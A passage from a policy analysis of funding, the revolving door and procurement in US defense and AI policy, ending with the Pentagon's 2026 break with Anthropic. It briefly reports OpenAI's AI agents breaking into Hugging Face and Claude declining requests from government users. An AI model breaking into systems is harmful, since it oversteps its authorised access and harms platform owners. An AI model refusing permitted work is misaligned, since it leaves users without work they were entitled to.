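A donor can pay a policy institute to reach a particular conclusion, though Freeman and Cleveland-Stout consider such arrangements rare. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates gave CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among governments that limits exports of missiles and drones. The agreement was blocking drone purchases the Emirates wanted to make. In leaked emails, the head of CNAS asked the Emirati ambassador whether the proposal was what he had in mind, and the ambassador later praised the study for helping to push the debate "in the right direction." In August 2020 the United States announced plans to sell the Emirates armed drones, but it had a different president by then, and the study may not have influenced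 the decision.

Donors can also fund people who already agree with them. If contractors give to institutes that favor a larger military, those institutes can hire more scholars who share that view. Congress will then hear that view more often, even if everyone involved is sincere.

Funding may also discourage researchers from asking some questions. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed grant managers and current and former staff of think tanks that study nuclear weapons. According to Freeman, nearly all the analysts said they censored themselves to avoid alienating funders. One grant manager said recipients know they may not get another grant if they are "very disloyal." People who agree to such interviews may be unhappier than their colleagues, but self-censorship leaves little written evidence, so interviews are one of the few ways to study it.

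A CSIS study of ammunition stocks shows how hard it is to tell these effects apart. The United States had sent so much ammunition to Ukraine that its own stocks were low, and CSIS proposed a "strategic munitions reserve." Lockheed Martin, which stood to sell munitions to such a reserve, had given CSIS hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the study quoted the company's chief executive. Neither the study nor the press coverage that Freeman checked mentioned the donations. CSIS replied that its scholars' conclusions "are theirs alone" and that it lists its donors on its website. It names funders in a report only if they paid for that report, and its general funds had paid for this one.

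CSIS would probably have recommended larger stocks even without Lockheed Martin's money, because the shortage was real. The donations could more easily have affected its position on smaller questions, such as whether taxpayers or manufacturers should pay for production lines that stand idle in peacetime.

Other institutes also told the Quincy researchers that donors do not influence their scholars. Outsiders cannot check this claim when an institute keeps its donors secret. The American Enterprise Institute does so, although a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support. The Heritage Foundation stopped accepting defense industry money so that nobody could suspect influence.

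Critics of contractor funding also have donors and policy positions. FAIR, a media watchdog that welcomed the Ukraine study, reports that the Quincy Institute's start-up money came mainly from the billionaires George Soros and Charles Koch. Quincy opposes what it calls an overly militarized foreign policy, and it says this position helped determine which donors it tracks. Its database covers companies and governments but not individuals or foundations, so researchers cannot use it to study the influence of donors like Quincy's own.

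### Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the United States should advance AI for its security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the commission's members also included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defense contracts.

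Schmidt kept investing in AI companies while he led the commission, Javers (2022) reported for CNBC in *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington*. Five months after his appointment, he invested in Beacon, a logistics startup that uses AI. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules, according to Fudzilla, a technology site that summarized the investigation. Records that EPIC (2021) obtained through a lawsuit show that he had reported his interests to the commission on a 38-page form, when a dozen pages is typical.

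Schmidt also had interests in China. Quartz reports that his foundation invested $17 million in 2019 in a fund connected to Chinese AI companies. That November he wrote in the commission's interim report that AI could not be separated from strategic competition with China. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, obtained emails in which his private staff asked commission employees to suggest people he could meet in China "in a personal capacity."

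The commission's final report, in March 2021, called for much higher federal spending on AI and opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, but it supported a commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. More spending would have helped Schmidt's American investments, but a harder line on China threatened his foundation's investment there. The commission's mandate probably influenced the report more than his investments did, because Congress had asked how to advance AI, not whether to limit it.

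After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that continued to make recommendations on AI and national security. He said in a statement to a Senate forum that leading the commission had shaped his vision for the country's future. Schmidt had been an investor, an official adviser and the founder of a policy institute in the same field, and no contractor discussed above combined these roles so completely.

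### Grants from AI companies

AI companies have begun to fund think tanks directly, though the known sums are small. In August 2026 OpenAI awarded $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models to 14 projects (Chalfant 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). The American Enterprise Institute will work with the liberal Urban Institute on how AI disrupts employment, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a new system of worker benefits.

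OpenAI announced the grants publicly, and they average about $70,000 in cash per project, so they are unlikely to sway researchers' conclusions. But OpenAI chose the theme, which was how society can adapt to AI and spread its gains. Scholars who want to study whether governments should slow AI development will need to find money elsewhere.

OpenAI was less open about another group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which does advocacy in California. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays an April 2026 report that people working with the coalition had not known OpenAI was funding it. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) called on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent.

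Anthropic has spent far more, but on advocacy. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, which promotes AI safeguards, and said the group could not use the money to influence elections. On the other side, Build American AI campaigns against heavy regulation with money from Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include technology investors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* says Build American AI almost certainly has other donors it does not name. Transformer, which depends on safety donors, also asks safety groups to disclose more.

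### Philanthropic money for AI safety

Much more money comes from philanthropists who worry about the dangers of AI. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it gave $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025. The grant was larger than all the contractor donations in Quincy's 2025 database combined, though Redwood mainly does technical research, not policy advice. OpenAI later brought in Redwood to help investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

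Industry allies call this funding improper influence. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a June 2026 report from a conservative group, describes a network of front groups and "captive think tanks" around Moskovitz. The figure in its title is misleading. It combines $5.9 billion already spent with $37.8 billion in pledges, according to a *New York Post* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The pledge total matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* of what Anthropic's seven founders would give if they donated 80 percent of their wealth, as they have promised. They have not yet given most of it, and it could go to any cause. Coefficient also spends heavily on global health and animal welfare.

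The critics have a better argument about conflicts of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major safety donor, were early investors in Anthropic, and that industry groups say the regulation these donors favor would help Anthropic against its rivals. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company to a nonprofit in 2025. They no longer profit personally from that stake, but the amount they can give away can still grow with Anthropic's value. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." It was funding AI safety years before Anthropic existed, so the donors believed in the cause before they had a stake in the company, just as Frank Gaffney supported missile defense before he received contractor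 money.

Funding congressional fellowships gives donors a more direct way to bring their views into government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of AI specialists who work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some critics fear that the fellows draw attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would bind AI companies now, while industry allies fear too much regulation. Scientific societies have paid for similar fellowships since the 1970s because Congress has few technical staff. Still, many people would object if Lockheed Martin paid even a well-qualified aide to the Armed Services Committee. Horizon's donors have less to sell to the government,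 but they also pay for staff who advise on laws that matter to them.

Safety donors also influence which views are heard. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and has urged others to correct its blind spots. Moskovitz's foundation once limited its support for right-of-center AI policy work, but later began to consider it case by case. In a forum discussion started by lukeprog, a commenter accepted that donors may refuse work they disagree with, but argued that such an important funder should say so openly. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. She says Coefficient does not fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A funder could also turn her down because it doubts that a pause would work, and outsiders could not tell the two reasons apart from the refusal alone.

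Institutions funded by AI safety donors defend themselves much as CSIS does. The Tarbell Center, which uses these donors' money to place journalists in newsrooms, says it keeps a "strict firewall" between funding and reporting, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is stricter and refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs, and the Center for AI Safety has published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

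These policies will matter more if Anthropic's employees become major donors. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out in September 2026 that the next wave of this money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. A nonprofit counting on those gifts would have a financial reason to want investors to value both companies highly while it judges whether their models are safe.

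## The movement of officials between government and suppliers

A company can hire officials who once dealt with it, and its executives can take government posts, a pattern known as the revolving door. An executive who joins the government may favor a former employer out of loyalty or because he still owns its shares. An official may favor a company in the hope of getting a job there, and may lobby former colleagues after being hired.

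*March of the Four-Stars* (Hartung and Fisher, 2023) gives examples of officers who moved to suppliers. In 2010 General James Cartwright stopped the Army from canceling JLENS, a surveillance balloon, and after he retired he joined the board of its maker, Raytheon. Rear Admiral James Murdoch managed the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship program until 2014 and then went to Lockheed Martin, which built some of the ships. He and other former officers later helped stop the Navy from retiring several of the ships. Both men may simply have believed in the weapons. Raytheon may also have wanted Cartwright because he already admired JLENS, so his later seat on the board does not prove that he saved the program in the hope of a job.

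### How many officials join contractors

The most thorough count is GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021). GAO matched records on the 1.5 million people who left the Pentagon or the armed forces from 2014 to 2019 with tax records and the personnel files of 14 large contractors. In 2019 these contractors employed 37,032 of these people, including 1,718 who had been senior officials or had worked in acquisition (buying).

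Only 102 of the 1,718 former officials were senior, including 75 generals and admirals, though Hartung and Fisher describe the whole group that way. The others were mostly mid-ranking program managers and contracting officers, who may be more useful to a company because they know how the Pentagon negotiates. Weapons makers hired nearly all of the 1,718. Raytheon employed 315, while McKesson, a drug distributor with $2.7 billion in Pentagon contracts that year, employed ten or fewer.

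Companies often do not know which of their employees are former government officials. Ten contractors gave GAO the names of 816 former officials, but the auditors found 1,149 at the same companies. An earlier GAO study, quoted in POGO's *Revolving Door Needs Repair*, estimated that at least nine former officials could have been working on the same contracts they had overseen in government.

Studies find that most of the highest-ranking officers go into defense work after they retire. Hartung and Fisher found that at least 26 of 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 had joined the arms industry, counting consultants, lobbyists and financiers as well as employees and board members. Only five or six of the 32 joined one of the ten largest contractors, while 15 advised smaller companies or sat on their boards. An earlier study by the watchdog group CREW,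 reported by the Center for Public Integrity, found that 70 percent of 108 retired three- and four-star officers had gone to contractors or consulting firms.

Hartung and Fisher also repeat a claim from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office that more than 90 percent of senior officials who enter the arms industry become lobbyists, but they themselves found only five lobbyists among the 26.

### Does hiring officials change contracts?

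*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) tests whether companies hire officials corruptly, as a reward for past favors, or for their knowledge and contacts. A company rewarding favors should see its contracts increase before the official arrives, while one seeking expertise should see the increase afterward. The study covers the careers of 420,153 executives and directors at 12,869 companies from 2000 to 2018.

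Emery and Faccio found that, on average, an agency gave any one company a contract in about 2.8 percent of years. After the company hired someone who had left that agency within the past two years, the chance rose by about two percentage points. Hiring people who had left earlier brought no such increase. Emery and Faccio conclude that companies hire former officials mainly for their current knowledge and connections, and they found no systematic evidence of illegal trades.

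But the increase was almost as large in the year before the hire as in the year after it, so the new executive cannot have caused all of it. Contracts also did not clearly fall when former officials left the company. Companies may therefore hire from an agency because they already expect more business with it.

The evidence on prices is more worrying. A company can bid low to win a contract and then ask for more money, and someone who knows the agency can help it do so. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after hiring a former official, and the price increases they obtained were 24 percent larger. The pattern was strongest in simple contracts, where unforeseen difficulties are less likely to explain an increase. In *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, Emery and Faccio estimate the extra cost at nearly $30 billion over the period,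 or about 2.5 percent of the $1.2 trillion in contracts that the 15 largest buying agencies gave to companies in the study.

*The Lion's Share* (2022), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares defense contracts before and after the attacks of September 2001, when spending rose suddenly. Companies that lobbied received about a third more than those that did not, and companies with former officials on their boards also did better. The gains were largest among companies poorly equipped to help the Pentagon and in contracts that received less scrutiny. The data cannot establish that the connections caused the gains.

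*From D.C. to VC* (Eliet-Doillet, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of access. It follows more than 400 former officials who joined venture capital firms. The law bars some former officials from contacting their old office on a company's behalf for a year. During that year, the startups their firms had invested in won awards from other parts of the government, but they won almost none from the official's old office until the ban ended. Knowledge of procedure would have been useful from the first day, so the delay suggests that personal access mattered too and that the ban works while it lasts.

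Egerod and McCrain found in *Lobbyists into Government* that lobbying firms also gained business when their employees moved in the other direction, into government jobs. All of this research measures who gets contracts or clients and at what price, but does not test whether the revolving door makes a government buy more weapons or reject a treaty.

### The Boeing tanker lease

Darleen Druyun's case is unusual because she confessed to trading favors for jobs. From 1993 to 2002 she was the Air Force's second-ranking weapons buyer. She oversaw negotiations to lease 100 KC-767A tankers, which are Boeing airliners converted to refuel other aircraft in flight.

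She did not initiate the lease. Joseph Schmitz, the Pentagon's inspector general, testified in *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Management* (2005) that Boeing proposed in February 2001 to convert 36 airliners into tankers. The Air Force began discussing a lease of 100 tankers after the September 11 attacks, although it had not identified an urgent need for new ones. Congress authorized the lease in January 2002.

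A lease would let the Air Force avoid paying the full price at once. But the Congressional Budget Office concluded that the arrangement was really a purchase, made through an entity that the government would control, and that it would cost significantly more than an ordinary purchase. Government Executive's *Budget office criticizes proposed tanker lease deal* (2003) puts the total at $22 billion if the Air Force bought the aircraft when the lease ended.

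In October 2002 Druyun secretly met Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, who offered her a $250,000 executive job, according to JURIST's *Former Boeing CFO sentenced* (2005). She did not withdraw from Boeing business until early November. She retired that month and in January joined Boeing's missile defense division. Boeing already employed her daughter and son-in-law.

Druyun pleaded guilty in April 2004 to conspiring to break the conflict-of-interest law. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004) records that she gave investigators false information in two interviews before admitting that she had favored Boeing. She had agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate and had given Boeing a competitor's pricing data. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that she approved a $412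 million settlement over the C-17 transport plane and paid $100 million too much for an upgrade to NATO's radar aircraft. She called one of her favors a "parting gift", which was the radar upgrade according to the magazine and the tanker price according to Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*.

The court sentenced Druyun to nine months in prison and Sears to four. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle the Druyun case and a separate one about its use of competitors' information in rocket contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006).

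Schmitz found that the fault went well beyond Druyun. Officials had not complied with five legal provisions and had skipped the required comparison with other ways of getting tankers. FlightGlobal reports that he mainly blamed four people, including Air Force secretary James Roche. His staff interviewed 88 people at the Pentagon but nobody at the White House, in Congress or at Boeing, so the review could not establish how much pressure came from outside the Pentagon.

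Congress had begun to scale back the tanker deal before Druyun's plea. In 2003 it allowed the Air Force to lease only 20 tankers and buy up to 80, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). It canceled the deal in 2004, according to NBC News' *Failed tanker deal described as Boeing 'bailout'*. In 2011 Boeing won a competition to supply a new tanker at a largely fixed price, and it has since lost more than $7 billion on the program.

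Boeing was the first to want the lease, and the Air Force, the White House and Congress soon supported it. Congress authorized the lease nine months before Druyun met Sears, so her job talks cannot have been the reason for it. Her corruption raised prices, and its discovery helped end the deal.

### The legal limits and their gaps

GAO's 2021 report summarizes the main rules for people leaving the Pentagon.

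| Restricted activity | Who is covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Representing a company on a contract or other specific matter the person worked on substantially | All former officials | Life |
| Representing a company on a specific matter under the person's responsibility in the last year of service | All former officials | 2 years |
| Contacting the former agency to influence a decision | Senior officials | 1 year |
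| Lobbying on Pentagon matters, including work behind the scenes | Generals, admirals and equivalent civilians | 1 or 2 years, depending on rank |
| Accepting pay from a contractor | Officials with certain roles in its contracts above $10 million | 1 year |
| Accepting contractor pay without an ethics letter | Certain senior and acquisition officials | 2 years |

An ethics letter is a written opinion from a government ethics counselor on how the rules apply to a particular job. Congress made these letters mandatory in 2008.

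The limits have several gaps. Where the lobbying ban does not apply, a former official may help a company prepare to approach his old agency, as long as he does not make the contact himself or share nonpublic information. The ban on pay does not cover a division that makes different products. When companies bid for contracts, they must certify that their employees obey several of the rules, but in 2021 the lobbying ban was not one of them.

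Enforcement is hard to judge. The Pentagon keeps a database of ethics letters, which POGO's *New Report Exposes Path of Top Pentagon Officials to Pentagon Contractors* calls incomplete and secret. GAO knew of only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff in a decade. The low number could reflect good behavior or a lack of records, since the inspector general's office told GAO that it does not track violations. An older rule required former officials to report their defense jobs, but GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* found that only 1,450 of 4,900 people had done so. Congress repealed the rule in 1996.

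In one recent violation, a product manager at the Pentagon hid his job talks with Amazon while working on a large cloud computing contract that Amazon wanted. The inspector general referred the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department declined it. The contract went to Microsoft.

These rules mostly concern people who leave government. For people who join from a company, the main safeguard is the law Druyun conspired to break, which forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. An official can comply by selling the affected asset or staying out of the matter, or can ask for a waiver. President Biden's ethics pledge also barred appointees from working on matters involving their former employers for two years, but President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Under a regulation that remains in force, officials should avoid such matters for one year unless their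 agency gives permission.

### AI companies and defense investors

The case for the revolving door is that the government needs people who understand what it buys and regulates. Most of the people who have trained the most capable AI models work for a few companies, at salaries no agency can match. If the government refused to hire them, it would have to rely on the companies for advice, as Rumsfeld's missile commission relied on engineers from Lockheed Martin and Boeing. Eliet-Doillet warns that a broad ban on the revolving door would also hurt startups, which lack the large contractors' experience with the government. Former executives also do not always defend the industry. William Perry, who had founded a defense electronics company, endorsed GAO's criticism of the Pentagon's nuclear plans in 1993.

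The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has identified many of the people who connect the Trump administration with AI and defense technology companies. The table gives their positions as of July 2026.

| Person | Government role | Tie to industry | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Army Reserve officer | Palantir's chief technology officer | Holds both positions |
| Andrew Bosworth | Army Reserve officer | Meta executive | Holds both positions |
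| Kevin Weil | Army Reserve officer | Moved from OpenAI to Meta | Holds both positions |
| Bob McGrew | Army Reserve officer | Formerly at OpenAI | Possible |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science council; formerly White House AI adviser | Venture capitalist who invests in defense technology | Documented, with a waiver |
| Michael Kratsios | President's science adviser | Formerly an executive at Scale AI | Possible |
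| Steve Feinberg | Deputy secretary of defense | Co-founder and former head of Cerberus, an investment firm | Possible |
| Michael Obadal | Under secretary of the Army | Formerly at Anduril | Possible |
| Marc Andreessen, Blake Masters | Defense Policy Board | Investors in defense technology | Hold both positions |
| Theo Wold | Defense Policy Board | Palantir | Holds both positions |

Sacks has the clearest conflict of interest. In 2025 the White House gave him waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while he kept some investments in those industries. An official needs such a waiver only if his finances would otherwise disqualify him, so the waivers document the conflict as well as making his work legal. Sacks advised on rules for a whole industry, whereas Druyun could raise the price of particular contracts. He also later helped to soften an executive order on reviewing new AI models.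 He has long opposed heavy regulation, so he might have given the same advice without the investments.

A past job creates a conflict of interest for Feinberg, Kratsios and Obadal only if they keep a financial interest in a company their decisions affect. Before the Senate confirmed him in March 2025, Feinberg promised to give up his stake in Cerberus. David Packard, who held the same post under Nixon, put his Hewlett-Packard shares in a trust and gave the gains to charity. Kratsios was the Pentagon's acting research chief in 2020, then joined Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and later returned to government.

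In June 2025, the four reservists became lieutenant colonels in a new unit that advises the Army on technology. The Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit their companies. That restriction is hard to apply to general advice, because a recommendation to buy more AI software helps Palantir even if nobody mentions the company.

In 2023 Sankar urged senators to have the Pentagon buy faster by making more use of Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most contracting rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software in March 2025, three months before Sankar joined the Army, so his commission cannot explain the decision. But the change may make personal connections more valuable. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, told the Bulletin that such agreements carry a risk of corruption. *The Lion's Share*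 found that connected companies gained most where scrutiny was weak.

The Defense Policy Board advises the defense secretary and does not award contracts, but its members can lend their standing to a company. Richard Perle, who had advised Reagan at Reykjavik, was on the board in August 2003 when he co-wrote a newspaper article in favor of the Boeing tanker lease. Boeing had committed $20 million to a venture fund he helped to run, and the article did not mention this.

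Family connections can also create conflicts of interest, as they did for Druyun. The president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital and led the firm's investment in Reflection AI, one of the companies that agreed in 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the president, and for other officials it does not cover the investments of their adult children.

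Former security officials have also joined the frontier labs and their owners. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired general who led the military command that defends North America, was a senior adviser to Elon Musk at SpaceX by 2023, before the company owned xAI. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, joined an advisory council at Anthropic in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after leaving the Army. The two-year lobbying ban for officers of his rank ended for him in 2026, so he is now allowed to lobby the Pentagon for OpenAI on matters he did not handle in office. These appointments are public, but any use of old contacts is only a possibility.

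## Frontier labs as military suppliers and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, after the company had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models earlier that year. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, all had agreements to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's models had been on those networks first, but the Pentagon was removing them because the company would not give up two limits on their use.

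### From Project Maven to the 2025 agreements

Project Maven, the Pentagon's first attempt to bring machine learning into military intelligence, began with software that analyzed images and video to monitor the Islamic State. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's role in the project, and Google did not renew its contract. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic continued the work. Maven is now a permanent program that runs on Palantir's software. Military research had likewise continued elsewhere after the protests at MIT and Stanford.

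In 2025, Google dropped its policy against using its AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance, a year after OpenAI dropped its own ban. Neither company had a large military AI business when it changed its rules. In November 2024, most of the military's work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024).

The Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would help it develop AI for important national security missions. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, which is small compared with what the labs earn from other customers. The Bulletin counted over $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had set aside for nine AI companies in one fiscal year, less than 1 percent of its budget.

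### What the labs agreed to build

The terms stayed secret until a news site sued the government for the documents. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted. All four labs agreed to build prototypes of AI tools that would improve "military advantage" or help commanders make decisions. The intended uses included logistics, intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, autonomous systems and "warfighting".

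The labs also agreed to advise the Pentagon. They would comment on its strategy for adopting frontier AI, brief officials on how well their models performed, predict how the technology would develop, and take part in simulated crises. Google would report on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the labs test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for buying AI.

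Contractors have often advised the government on what it should buy from them, as they did in the early years of SDI. The Pentagon goes further in its agreements with the labs by also asking them to forecast the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks labs emphasize risks that suit them, such as an arms race with other countries, and she would prefer independent assessments. Even if she is right, the labs may have the clearest view of what is coming, which is the reason the Pentagon gives in the contracts for asking them.

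A later version of OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. Arms makers also send technicians to maintain their equipment in the field, but an engineer who adjusts an AI system may affect which information a commander sees.

### From prototype to production without a second competition

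The Pentagon made these deals as Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard contracting rules. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s, and Congress has gradually extended them to the whole Defense Department. An AI company would typically go through these steps:

1. The Pentagon describes a problem, and companies propose solutions in short papers, slides or video demonstrations. Officials can pick several companies and do not have to score them against criteria fixed in advance.
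2. Officials and each chosen company negotiate a prototype agreement from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". Everything is open to negotiation, including who owns the data. The project must usually involve a company that rarely works for the Pentagon, or one that shares the cost.
3. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production from the same company without another competition, as long as it chose the company competitively for the prototype. It can use a second Other Transaction agreement or a standard contract.
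4. If production will cost more than $100 million, a designated official must state in writing that using this authority is essential to national security and notify the defense committees in Congress, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4022* (2023).

The third step made the method attractive to technology companies. Before Congress strengthened this authority in a law for 2016, many startups built a successful prototype and then ran out of money while waiting for a production contract. Now a company that wins a small trial can receive years of orders without competing against its rivals again. It is unclear how far those rivals can challenge the decision in court.

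Pentagon spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. About 90 percent of the money from 2021 to 2024 went to prototypes. Four established contractors, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, together received $8.2 billion directly over those four years, about an eighth of the total.

Defense officials cannot tell how well the method works. GAO found that the Pentagon does not record which standard production contracts began as Other Transaction prototypes, so nobody knows how many prototypes led to weapons or software in use. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in 2021 and 2022 that officials did not know how many of these agreements existed. Congress receives an annual list that is not released to the public.

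Faster procurement has not prevented expensive mistakes. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, then cut the program back after problems with the hardware and software. GAO reviewed 18 weapons programs that had used Other Transaction prototypes and found that ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said standard contracts let them see more of a company's costs and make overpayment less likely.

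The Trump administration nevertheless wants more of these agreements. Hegseth gave instructions to use them for software, and Trump ordered a general preference for them in April 2025. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) says one aim is for companies to pay as much of the development cost as possible. However, GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) found that spending on information technology through these agreements held steady through 2025.

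Few terms are standard, so a rule on how the military may use AI can depend on one clause in a private negotiation. The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed such a clause while extending their July 2025 agreement to classified networks.

### The break with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic more than on any other lab. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called the department's sole reliance on one model a mistake. That model was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had built into its Maven software.

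Anthropic had relaxed many of its usual rules for national security customers, but it still prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, which would have ended both prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new wording, and that Amodei refused on the 26th.

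The government did more than end the negotiation. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk and issued a directive forbidding military contractors to do business with it. The directive had "no legal effect", according to Law & Crime, but a company that depended on Pentagon contracts had good reason to obey it. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply the classified networks.

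Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of it by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The military could not do without them immediately. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from March that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic's two prohibitions had never covered targeting in which people make the decisions.

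Replacing Claude took a little longer than the 180 days, which ran out at the start of September. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon holds that the president, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that no private company should be able to add its own rules. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, according to WFMD. The Pentagon also had a reasonable practical worry that a model might refuse a request unexpectedly, or that a commander might have to argue with a supplier about a contract during an operation. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude itself, so users may discover a limit only when the model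 declines a request. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that this had happened to government users more than once. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The court also noted a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way overseas.

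Anthropic says that current models are not reliable enough to choose human targets on their own. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports Amodei's argument that existing law on surveillance has gaps. For instance, federal agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could assemble millions of these records into profiles. A promise to obey the law would not rule this out. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon could have bought another lab's model.

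Anthropic's argument about weapons is easier to defend than its argument about surveillance. Aircraft makers tell the Air Force how fast and how high a plane can safely fly without being accused of making military policy. A warning that a model makes too many mistakes to fire weapons by itself is similar, although the Air Force can decide to exceed a plane's limits and Anthropic wanted a prohibition. Surveillance is a question of policy more than engineering, and in a democracy legislators normally decide such questions. But Congress had not closed the legal gaps Amodei described, and other checks were getting weaker. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon had sharply reduced its testing of major weapons and its work on preventing civilian harm.

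A clause in a supplier's contract is a poor replacement for such checks, partly because the supplier may not know when someone breaks it. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic filed on 9 March (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). It filed its wider complaint in a federal district court in San Francisco. The early rulings in the table come from the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

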